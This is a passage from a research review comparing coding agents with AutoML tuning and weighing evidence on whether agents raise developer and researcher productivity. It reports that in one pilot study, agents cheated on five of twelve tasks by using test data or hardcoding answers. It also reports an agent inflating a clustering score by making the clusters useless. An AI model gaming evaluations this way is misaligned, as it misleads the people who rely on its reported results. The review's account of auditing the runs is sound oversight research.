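Easier access may also have contributed to the acceleration. OpenAI first released Codex only for the command line, then added apps for Mac and Windows and opened it to people with free accounts. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, but nobody has worked out how much of that growth came from the models and how much from easier access.

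Codex provides a better test because people with access to the same model used it at very different rates, from under 1% of personal users to nearly all of OpenAI's staff. Johnston and colleagues argue that use would be similar across these groups if adoption depended only on what a model can do. They attribute the differences to circumstances such as access to the relevant files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the output.

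Many people with personal accounts never write code, so the raw gap exaggerates the effect of circumstances. Comparing engineers is fairer. Codex accounted for more than 90% of the average OpenAI engineer's output tokens by March 2026, against the 26.8% for engineers elsewhere in June. This gap is also too large, because the data leave out rival agents and OpenAI's staff may get new models early. But only a great deal of unrecorded use could close a gap of more than 60 points, so model quality alone can't determine uptake.

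That result compares the same tool in different places, so it shows that circumstances matter for agents, but not that they explain why agents spread further than AutoML. Agents might have needed models of a certain quality before training or free access could help. This possibility probably deserves some weight, since earlier research prototypes of agents did not spread in the same way. The gap between OpenAI and outside organisations may also be partly a delay. According to Johnston and colleagues, use in outside organisations by June 2026 looked much like use inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025, and the share for outside engineers had grown about fivefold since the start of the year.

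AutoML is also evidence that quality alone doesn't explain which tools researchers take up. Better search methods than grid and random search existed for years, but most researchers didn't use them.

### Do grid search and defaults count as AutoML?

Defenders of AutoML can argue that researchers did take it up and that the surveys' definition is too narrow. Hasebrook and colleagues count grid search as automated, because a program tries the values without further help. By that definition, only about half of the conference authors who tuned did so by hand.

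Some default settings may come from large searches, so researchers who start from defaults may be using the results of those searches. The experienced participants in Anand and colleagues' experiment left 11 of the 15 settings at their defaults, relying on values that had worked for other people. We can't tell from the experiment how much the defaults helped, because the participants who started with them were also more experienced.

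AutoML has had more influence than the number of Bayesian optimization users suggests. Default settings are weaker evidence of this than grid search, since many defaults come from habit or manual trials, and using a value that someone else found is not the same as using the tool that found it. But grid search automates only the repetition, and the researcher still picks every value it tries.

If AutoML is defined broadly enough to include three nested loops, then language-model tools should include autocompletion and chatbots as well as agents. By that measure, about three quarters of the academic researchers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey used AI at work. The gap between half of the conference authors and three quarters of the academics is much smaller than the gap between Bayesian optimization and agents. But this compares different groups, six years apart, and ignores how much of their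 work people did with each tool, which is where the two kinds of tool differ most.

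## Are coding agents now doing the tuning that AutoML was built for?

Coding agents do tune models, often without being specifically asked to. But in the few tests that gave agents and Bayesian optimization the same budget, agents working alone at best tied. The best results came from combining the two. There is much less evidence on how many researchers tune models with agents.

### Editing the script instead of choosing from a list

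If the researcher with the image classifier lists only the learning rate and the number of layers, a Bayesian optimizer will never try a different way of cropping the photographs. An agent can change any line of the training script. It might halve the learning rate or replace the whole network. After each change, it runs the training, keeps the new script if the score beats the best so far, and otherwise restores the old one. It chooses each change using a log of earlier attempts and the language model's general knowledge, without a surrogate to predict the score of an untried version.

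Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, made this method famous in March 2026 with a project called autoresearch. The agent edits one file of about 630 lines that trains a small language model, and each training run lasts five minutes. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made a larger language model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain on an internal model after 37 experiments overnight. Both results are self-reported, and neither is a comparison with a tuning library.

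Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He answered that architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. The changes his agent kept support the critics more than he acknowledged. Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* reproduces a chart of one run in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. Many were ordinary hyperparameter values, such as a smaller batch size, two higher learning rates and a network nine layers deep. A tuning library could have tried all of these if someone had listed them as options.

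Luck alone probably doesn't explain the 15. Suppose that no change had any effect and that the scores varied only by chance. The $k$th run would then set a new record with probability $1/k$, so the number of changes kept would be about

$$\sum_{k=2}^{83} \frac{1}{k} \approx 4$$

A few of the 15 may still be worthless, which is a reason to repeat the training with and without each one.

### Agents and optimizers on the same budget

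In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch to compare nine methods. Each method got 24 hours of training on one processor, and the group repeated this three times from different random starting points. For the conventional methods, a program extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, and the group chose the range of each by hand. The score is bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts new text, so lower is better.

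| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | Nothing | about 0.991 | no figure |
| Language model (Qwen3.5-27B) | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Code-editing agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | The whole script | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Code-editing agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | The whole script | 0.9770 | 5% |
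| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization in Optuna | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Centaur (Claude Opus 4.6 with a conventional optimizer) | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code-editing agents fall short of the best conventional methods. But the gap between the Opus agent and TPE is only 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error, so the two are tied on this evidence. The agent using Qwen, a weaker model, was clearly behind TPE. Random search improved on the starting settings only about a quarter as much as TPE did, partly because more than half of its runs crashed.

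When Qwen could choose only among the 14 settings, it did worse than random search, making tiny changes and staying in a narrow region. The freedom to edit code helped it much more than the ability to pick numbers.

The 24-hour budget excluded the time that the language models took to respond, which favours the agents. On the other hand, the "agent" had no tools. It received the best script so far with a log of results and returned a new script, so it couldn't look up a paper or investigate a crash as Claude Code could.

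In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) also found close to a tie on a different kind of problem, making predictions from tables of data. They adapted the autoresearch loop to this task, used Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 as the agent, and gave it 50 training runs on each of four data sets. On average, the loop ended 0.1% behind TPE with the same number of runs, and the language model cost $20 to $50 per data set.

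Sergazinov and colleagues blame the way the loop searches. The agent tended to return to the same few techniques, although different data sets needed different combinations. It also tried one edit at a time, without a model of how the settings affect the score. The researchers think this hurt most with numerical settings such as the learning rate, which offered much of the available gain and which Bayesian optimization was designed to tune.

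### Longer runs and messier problems

Karpathy's runs take five minutes, so a mistake wastes little time. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, used the same approach for twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations, where one run could take 19 hours on several processors. They ran more than 220 experiments on two systems, one that finds books a customer may buy next and one that sorts books into clusters.

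For the first system, the score was how often a customer's next purchase appeared among six suggested books. Engineers had spent four weeks tuning it by hand and reached 3.79%. The group then tried progressively more elaborate agents:

| Set-up | Best score | Compared with hand tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that could change only settings and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98 times |
| Agent that could rewrite the training script | 4.17% | 1.10 times |
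| The same, with a second agent that repaired each script before it ran | 5.48% | 1.45 times |
| The same, with a third agent that suggested a new direction when progress stalled | 6.90% | 1.82 times |

The agent whose allowed changes were most like an AutoML tool's did no better than the engineers. But the group did not run these set-ups as a controlled experiment. Each one built on the previous work, so some of the later gains may come from more runs. The 6.90% was the best result across 11 evaluation dates, and the average was 6.18%. Since the comparison was with hand tuning, we can't tell how a Bayesian optimizer would have done.

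Chandran and colleagues describe five ways in which the agents wasted effort:

- **Crashes:** 18% of the runs on the first system failed for technical reasons, as did 37% in the worst batch on the second.
- **Forgetting:** the agent tried 100 passes through the training data at least six times, although its instructions said that this had already failed.
- **Stalling:** it made small changes for five runs in a row without any real improvement.
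- **Ignoring cost:** it treated a 15-hour run like a half-hour one.
- **Chasing the score:** it raised the score for the clusters by making them so small that they were useless.

A Bayesian optimizer would not forget in this way, but it would be just as likely to exploit a bad score. It would also have missed the agent's most interesting find. During a run meant to test something else, the agent noticed that the system left out about 83% of the books and wrote a fallback that placed them using their text alone. Nobody had asked for this fallback, so it would not have been in the optimizer's search space.

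Agents usually make much more ordinary improvements. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, in fields from astronomy to genomics. Each agent had 12 hours and eight processors to improve each model. At least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark, and the average gain ranged from 4.4% for Codex to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two benchmarks, on electrical power flow and images of Mars, account for more than half of the Opus average. The researchers come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and two of the four agents are Anthropic's.

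Hyperparameter tuning was the most common approach for all three agents whose methods the group analysed, at 56% for Opus, 48% for Gemini and 44% for Codex. These are probably shares of the 25 benchmark tasks, because every figure is a multiple of 4% and Codex's categories add up to more than 100%. If so, Opus relied on tuning in 14 tasks. Changes based on the science itself were rare. All four entrants were agents, so the averages don't show how much of the gain a tuning library could have achieved.

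The agents also needed supervision. In a pilot study with the original code and data, they cheated on five of 12 tasks, for example by using the test set or writing the final answers into the code. Bayesian optimizers can overfit a validation score, but they can't rewrite the evaluation script. After Zhong and colleagues withheld the test data and had another agent audit each run, they found no more cheating.

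Outside machine learning, there may be little to tune. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) asked Claude Code to beat the published results of eleven algorithms, in areas such as molecular simulation and image segmentation. The agent reported success on all eleven, each within a working day. The gains came from new algorithms, better data structures and faster code rather than better settings. Suwannik did not check the code independently and calls the results preliminary. The agent also chose which measure to improve and on which data set, which makes this success rate less impressive.

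### Successors to autoresearch

Newer systems try to broaden the search. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) splits a run into several branches at intervals, including after about a third and two thirds of the budget, and continues only the most successful branch. *PrimeScientist* (2026) uses part of its budget to decide which research direction deserves more effort. On eight optimization tasks and puzzles, it scored higher than the autoresearch loop with fewer attempts.

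These ideas resemble older ones from AutoML, where schedulers also stop weak trials early. Agents face the same problem of dividing a fixed budget among candidates. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) tests how long each candidate should train when the total is 20 hours of processor time, enough for 60 candidates at 20 minutes each or 12 at 100 minutes each. Shorter runs let agents test more ideas, but they may favour a version that would fall behind in a longer run.

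Most of this work compares agents with other agents. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six agent strategies in 324 runs, and *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) tests four agents on 15 medical tasks. Such tests help developers improve agents, but they can't show whether a researcher would have done as well with Optuna.

### Agents that use an optimizer

Sergazinov and colleagues got better results when the agent wrote the search space and TPE searched it. A person first divides a model into parts, such as data preparation, architecture and training. The agent writes alternative code for each part and tests that it runs. TPE then chooses among these alternatives while it tunes the usual hyperparameters. The agent does its work once per type of model, at a cost of about $10, and never sees the data.

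On the four data sets where the autoresearch loop finished 0.1% behind ordinary TPE, this method finished 1.3% ahead with the same 50 runs. Across 45 data sets, the average gain was 0.6%. The method did not help RealMLP, whose defaults were already carefully tuned.

An agent can also call the optimizer while the search is running. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent, Sara, which they built at Meta. Sara reads a description of the problem, sets up the search and gets suggestions from a Bayesian optimizer. It can accept a suggestion, change it, or narrow the search ranges partway through.

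On mathematical test problems without a description, Sara did about as well as the tuning library Ax. Methods that relied mainly on a language model did much worse, and sometimes worse than spreading the trials evenly at random. When tuning neural networks with a description of the task, Sara found good settings sooner than Ax, but the final results were similar. Finding good settings sooner would most help researchers who can do only a few training runs. The advantage is probably smaller for a new method, because the language model has less information about which settings suit it.

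Centaur, which won in the study by Ferreira and colleagues, did badly in these tests. On two of the three network-tuning tasks, it typically did worse than the evenly spread trials. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that it called the language model too late. Each of the three groups found that its own combination of language model and optimizer performed best, so the evidence for combining the two is stronger than the evidence for any particular design.

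### How many researchers tune this way?

Autoresearch has clearly drawn public interest. The project had 12,439 forks, or copies on GitHub, by 10 June 2026, according to legost.in's *autoresearch* listing. But making a fork takes one click, and the number doesn't show how many people ran the code or whether they were researchers. It also leaves out anyone who asks Claude Code or Codex to improve a model without using autoresearch.

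That second group may be much larger. The agents in the study by Zhong and colleagues had only a general instruction to improve a score, and they often tuned hyperparameters. A researcher who asks an agent for better accuracy will probably get some tuning, even if she would say in a survey that she doesn't use AutoML.

AutoML libraries could gain from coding agents, which can write the search space and connecting code that put many researchers off. The number of GitHub projects that import Optuna would then rise even as fewer people used it directly. But an agent may not need a library. When Brunzema and colleagues hid the optimizer's suggestions from Sara, it devised its own search strategies and occasionally wrote a Bayesian optimizer from scratch. In the experiments where agents did use an existing optimizer, the researchers had set them up to do so. These experiments therefore don't show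 whether an ordinary coding agent would choose a tuning library unprompted, which could decide whether AutoML libraries gain or lose users.

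## Do people who use coding agents get more done?

People who use coding agents probably get more done, but by less than most of them believe. For recent tools, the more careful estimates put the increase in finished work between a few percent and about 50%, while the median respondent in a 2026 survey reported working three times as fast. Most of the evidence comes from software companies and open-source projects, and hardly any from machine learning research.

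### Trials with random assignment

Developers who choose to use an agent may differ from those who don't, for example by being keener or having easier work. A randomized trial avoids this problem, because chance decides who gets the tool or which tasks they may use it for. The first trials tested coding assistants. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which an assistant made developers 55.8% more productive at writing a small web server. It also cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an assistant completed 26% more tasks.

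Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, saw weaknesses in results like these. A basic web server probably resembles a lot of the code that language models learn from, which makes the tool look more useful than it is. The number of completed tasks can also rise because developers split the same work into smaller tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) therefore used real work and defined each task in advance.

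Sixteen developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in open-source projects that they already worked on, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including the time they spent responding to reviewers. The group measured the effect as

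$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time when AI is allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time when AI is not allowed}]} - 1$$

Over 246 tasks, $S$ was 0.19, so the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. A task that takes two hours without AI would have taken them 2 hours 23 minutes, but they would have believed it took 1 hour 36 minutes. The machine learning experts the group asked for forecasts made the same mistake, expecting a cut of 38%.

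The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The tools date from the first half of 2025, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers knew their projects very well, after five years on average, and the projects were large and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap between what developers believed and what the researchers measured matters more, because so much of the other evidence relies on people's own estimates.

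METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Period | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the 16, who returned | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
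| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The returning developers seem to have gone from slower to faster, but the intervals for both the returning and the new developers include zero effect.

METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

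When developers withhold tasks from a trial, the trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and one big task that would take 20 hours by hand and two hours with an agent. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks with that same 20-to-2 difference. All nine tasks take 36 hours without AI and 17.2 hours with it, a cut of 52%. If the developer withholds the big task, the measured cut is only 5%. The 52% cut doesn't mean that AI more than doubles the developer's output, because without AI the big task might have waited for years.

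Developers who use several agents at once also can't easily say how long each task took, because they work on one task while an agent runs on another. METR believes the true speed gain is larger than its estimates. Based on conversations with participants, it also believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it treats the trial as only very weak evidence for the size of that change.

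Finishing a task sooner can also make the next one harder. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an online study in which some participants worked with chatbots and others with agents. The agent users did better on the first task but understood their code much less well. When they had to extend it, they were about as accurate as the chatbot users, even though they started from better code. Not understanding the code would probably be a bigger problem for a researcher who has to explain her method in a paper than for someone writing a throwaway script.

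### Pull requests and releases

Company records cover far more people than any trial, but nobody assigned the tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

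That ratio includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company over the same period. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used an AI tool, and adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after taking up an agent, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

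He and colleagues' preferred estimate for April 2026 is 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. AI use may not have caused all of that later growth, since people who ship a lot of code also accumulate a lot of AI-written code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, but neither result is statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also regard their own estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company put no limit on what its developers could spend on AI.

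The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed flat.

These checks on quality are coarse, because reviewing changed too. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI program rose from about 19% to 84%. Rushed reviewers may approve bad code, and the damage may not appear until after the study ended. The gain was also expensive. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7.

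Microsoft's engineers gained less. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. Over the next four months, these engineers merged 24% more pull requests than a statistical model predicted they would have without the tools, based on the output of engineers who used neither. To check the model, the researchers pretended that the tools had arrived in October 2025. The model then found a change of −1.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero, as it should be.

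The 24% gain comes on top of any gain from code completion and chat, which had been available to Microsoft's engineers for years. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their study.

They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. In weeks with five or more days of agent use, engineers merged 50% more pull requests than in weeks with none. This comparison probably overstates the tools' effect, because an engineer who spends a week on holiday or in meetings merges very little and doesn't use an agent either.

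Merged code may still not reach anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work unattended:

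| Measure | Output compared with the matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between the two, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They describe each stage with a production function that combines the output of the previous stage, $X$, with human effort, $H$. Their estimated elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, a low value. If the two had equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the function would be

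$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Both inputs start at 1, so $Y$ is also 1. If an agent raises $X$ to 2.8 and people's effort stays the same, $Y$ rises to 1.24. At that level of effort, $Y$ could not exceed 1.26 even with unlimited code. This is a more restrictive version of Amdahl's law, because extra output from one stage adds almost nothing until people do more at the next.

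Releases are an imperfect measure too, since some contain more improvements than others. To see whether people used the extra software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces for apps and other programs. The number of new apps rose, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

The 180% rise in commits is far above the 24% rise in merged pull requests at Microsoft. The two studies count different things, but how people join each sample may also matter. Someone with a new idea for a program has a good reason to install an agent that week, and would have written a lot of code anyway. To guard against this, Demirer and colleagues required the matched developers to be active on the same date, and ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. But past activity doesn't reveal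 a developer's plans for the following months.

It isn't clear who gains most. The field experiments with early assistants found larger gains among less experienced developers, but Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarises a study in which seasoned developers got the gains. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between engineers of different seniority. In the Microsoft study, both the newest and the longest-serving engineers gained more than those in the middle, though some of the newest were probably still settling in and would have sped up anyway.

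### Comparing researchers who use agents with those who don't

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a command-line agent or similar tool more than once a week. Most said they used AI to write code for analysing data, so their work somewhat resembles the analysis stage of a machine learning project.

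Agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than other researchers at the same career stage and in the same discipline. They also started about 10% more empirical projects and submitted more grant proposals. They did not submit more papers to journals, perhaps because journal papers take longer to finish, or because agents help more with starting a project than with polishing it.

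The survey also found that some groups were much more likely to use agents than others, so we can't simply credit the agents with the extra papers. About 39% of economists used agents, compared with 6% of public health researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used them, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as those with typically female ones, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others. Any trait that makes people more likely both to use an agent and to write papers will make the agent look more effective than it is, a problem known as selection bias.

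Anthropic adjusted for career stage and discipline, but not for university. Suppose agents have no effect, and researchers at top universities post two working papers in six months while everyone else posts one. If 28 of 100 researchers at top universities use agents, and 20 of 100 elsewhere do, the 48 users post 76 papers, or 1.58 each, and the 152 non-users post 224, or 1.47 each. The users post 7% more papers per person only because a larger share of them work at top universities.

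The 7% gap between universities is too small to explain the 75% gap by itself. Traits the survey didn't measure, such as ambition or programming skill, could have a stronger influence on both agent use and output. The timing also suggests that agents don't explain the whole result. Many social scientists probably took up agents after the burst of interest in late December 2025, so some of the papers they counted would have been written before they used agents.

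Anthropic doesn't claim that the agents caused the difference. The survey is the first stage of a study in which Anthropic gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code, and that experiment should provide much better evidence than this comparison. The sample also leans towards people curious about AI, since the invitation offered access to a paid Claude account.

### What users say about their own gains

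Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. The median reported speed gain was 3 times, meaning that tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median reported value gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

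Speed gain and value gain differ when people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose the researcher with the image classifier spends 36 hours of her week on her usual work, without AI, and four hours getting an agent to build an interactive page that displays the misclassified photographs. The page would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so her speed gain is 3.9. But she would never have spent 120 hours on that page. If it is worth as much to her project as eight hours of her usual work, her 40-hour week was worth 44 hours of usual work, and her value gain is only 1.1.

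Her speed gain is exactly 1 on the tasks that she would have done without AI, because the agent didn't help with any of them. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes gains on old tasks from gains on new ones. Her value gain falls between her speed gains on old and new tasks. Epoch AI similarly treats its own estimates of the time that engineers save with Codex as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

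METR tried to measure the value AI adds by asking respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without it, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. Their answers were only moderately consistent. They also estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027.

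These figures are probably too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI were presumably more likely to reply. METR recruited others through GitHub, X and its employees' professional networks. Its staff also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two questions. They could check the public output of two, and both had overstated their gains.

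METR's own employees reported the lowest value gains of any group. They know how wrong developers in the 2025 trial were about their own productivity, which may make them better judges or may lead them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI had cut the time they took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If METR's respondents overestimated by the same factor, the speed gain of 3 times would really be about 2, and the value gain of 1.4 to 2 times would be between 0.94 and 1.34. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using better tools a year later, but an error of that size would eliminate the gain at the lower end of the reported value range.

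In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a review of research on coding assistants, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) also found that developers' opinions were mostly positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave many more neutral and negative results. The studies they reviewed used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, typically five each, which is one reason their results are hard to combine.

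### How much applies to machine learning researchers?

Of these studies, METR's survey probably includes the most machine learning researchers, but its categories of "researchers" and "academics and PhD students" don't separate them from people in other fields. Polls at AI companies sample machine learning researchers more closely. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of the reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and about 130 through Slack for Claude Mythos. METR suspects that people answering such polls count new tasks at the full time they would have taken by hand, as in the example of the interactive page.

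A researcher might gain more from a coding agent than the engineers did, because her image classifier is a small, recent project that she wrote herself. He et al. found a gain of 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The developers who slowed down in METR's first trial were working on projects that averaged over a million lines of code.

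A machine learning researcher's finished research may well benefit less from a coding agent than her coding does. A paper is more like a software release than a commit, because she has to wait for training runs, decide whether the results are sound and explain them. If an agent lets her run twice as many experiments but she can only think carefully about the same number, most of the extra results will be wasted. None of these studies counted finished machine learning projects, so this is a guess based on how gains shrank at later stages in other kinds of work.

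The 2020 AutoML tuning competition compared search methods on equal budgets, a cleaner comparison than any in the studies of coding agents, but it measured model scores rather than how much researchers got done. Xin and colleagues' interviewees remembered AutoML saving them time, but their recollections have the same weakness as the self-reports about agents.

A trial could provide better evidence than any of this by giving a random half of a group of machine learning researchers the tool for several months and counting the projects each half finishes. This would be fairly easy for AutoML, because many researchers are used to tuning by hand. For coding agents, METR's experience suggests that some of the most enthusiastic users would refuse to join because they might have to work without one.

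## Does wide use of a tool speed up machine learning research as a whole?

Wide use of a tool is a poor predictor of faster research. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff took up Codex between August 2025 and June 2026, yet a leading public index of AI capabilities kept rising at about the same rate as before. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, probably mostly because of AI. Both findings can be right, because many steps separate a researcher's use of an agent from a laboratory's progress.

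### From users to faster research

A coding agent speeds up a laboratory's research as a whole only if researchers use it for a large part of their work, it saves them time on that work, and they spend the saved time on something useful. The laboratory also needs enough processors, reviewers and promising ideas to turn the extra work into results.

Take two invented laboratories with 100 researchers each. At laboratory A, 90 people use an agent for coding and become 1.36 times as fast overall, like the researcher who spent 40% of her time on code. They spend part of the saved time on plots that nobody needs, which leaves a value gain of 1.2. At laboratory B, only 30 people use an agent, but they hand it whole experiments and deliver three times as much as before. Average output per researcher rises to

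$$0.9 \times 1.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.18 \;\text{ at A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.6 \;\text{ at B}$$

Laboratory A has three times the uptake of laboratory B and less than a third of its gain.

Measures of code volume have a similar weakness. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried in a post to infer the research gain from that figure. A reader replied that if engineers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and every finished piece of work needs code and this other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could only double the finished work, and the code along with it. So an eightfold rise must include a lot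 of code that people would not have written before, or the proportions must have changed.

Even useful extra work may not speed up progress in proportion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI progress, includes a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which parallel researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling the effort yields less than double the progress. Two agents that see the same weak result may well propose the same fix. Ideas can also become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. If machine learning is similar, laboratories need some of the gain from agents just to maintain their old pace.

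### When processors are the limit

An agent can write ten versions of an image classifier in an afternoon. If each takes a day to train and the researcher has only one machine, she still gets one result a day. She can partly make up for this by choosing the most promising version or testing on a tenth of the photographs. The main dispute about whether agents can speed up a whole laboratory is how far such choices can substitute for more processors.

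A production function like the one Demirer and colleagues used for software releases can describe this. Let $L$ be research labour, including the work of agents, and $K$ the computing power for experiments. With equal weights, research output is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is between labour and computing power. When $\sigma$ is 1, the function becomes $R = \sqrt{KL}$. The table starts both inputs at 1, keeps $K$ there and raises only labour:

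| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (labour can't replace processors at all) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, laboratory A's research output rises by only 8% and laboratory B's by 23%. The elasticity matters little for gains of this size unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal if agents come to do the work of a hundred times as many researchers.

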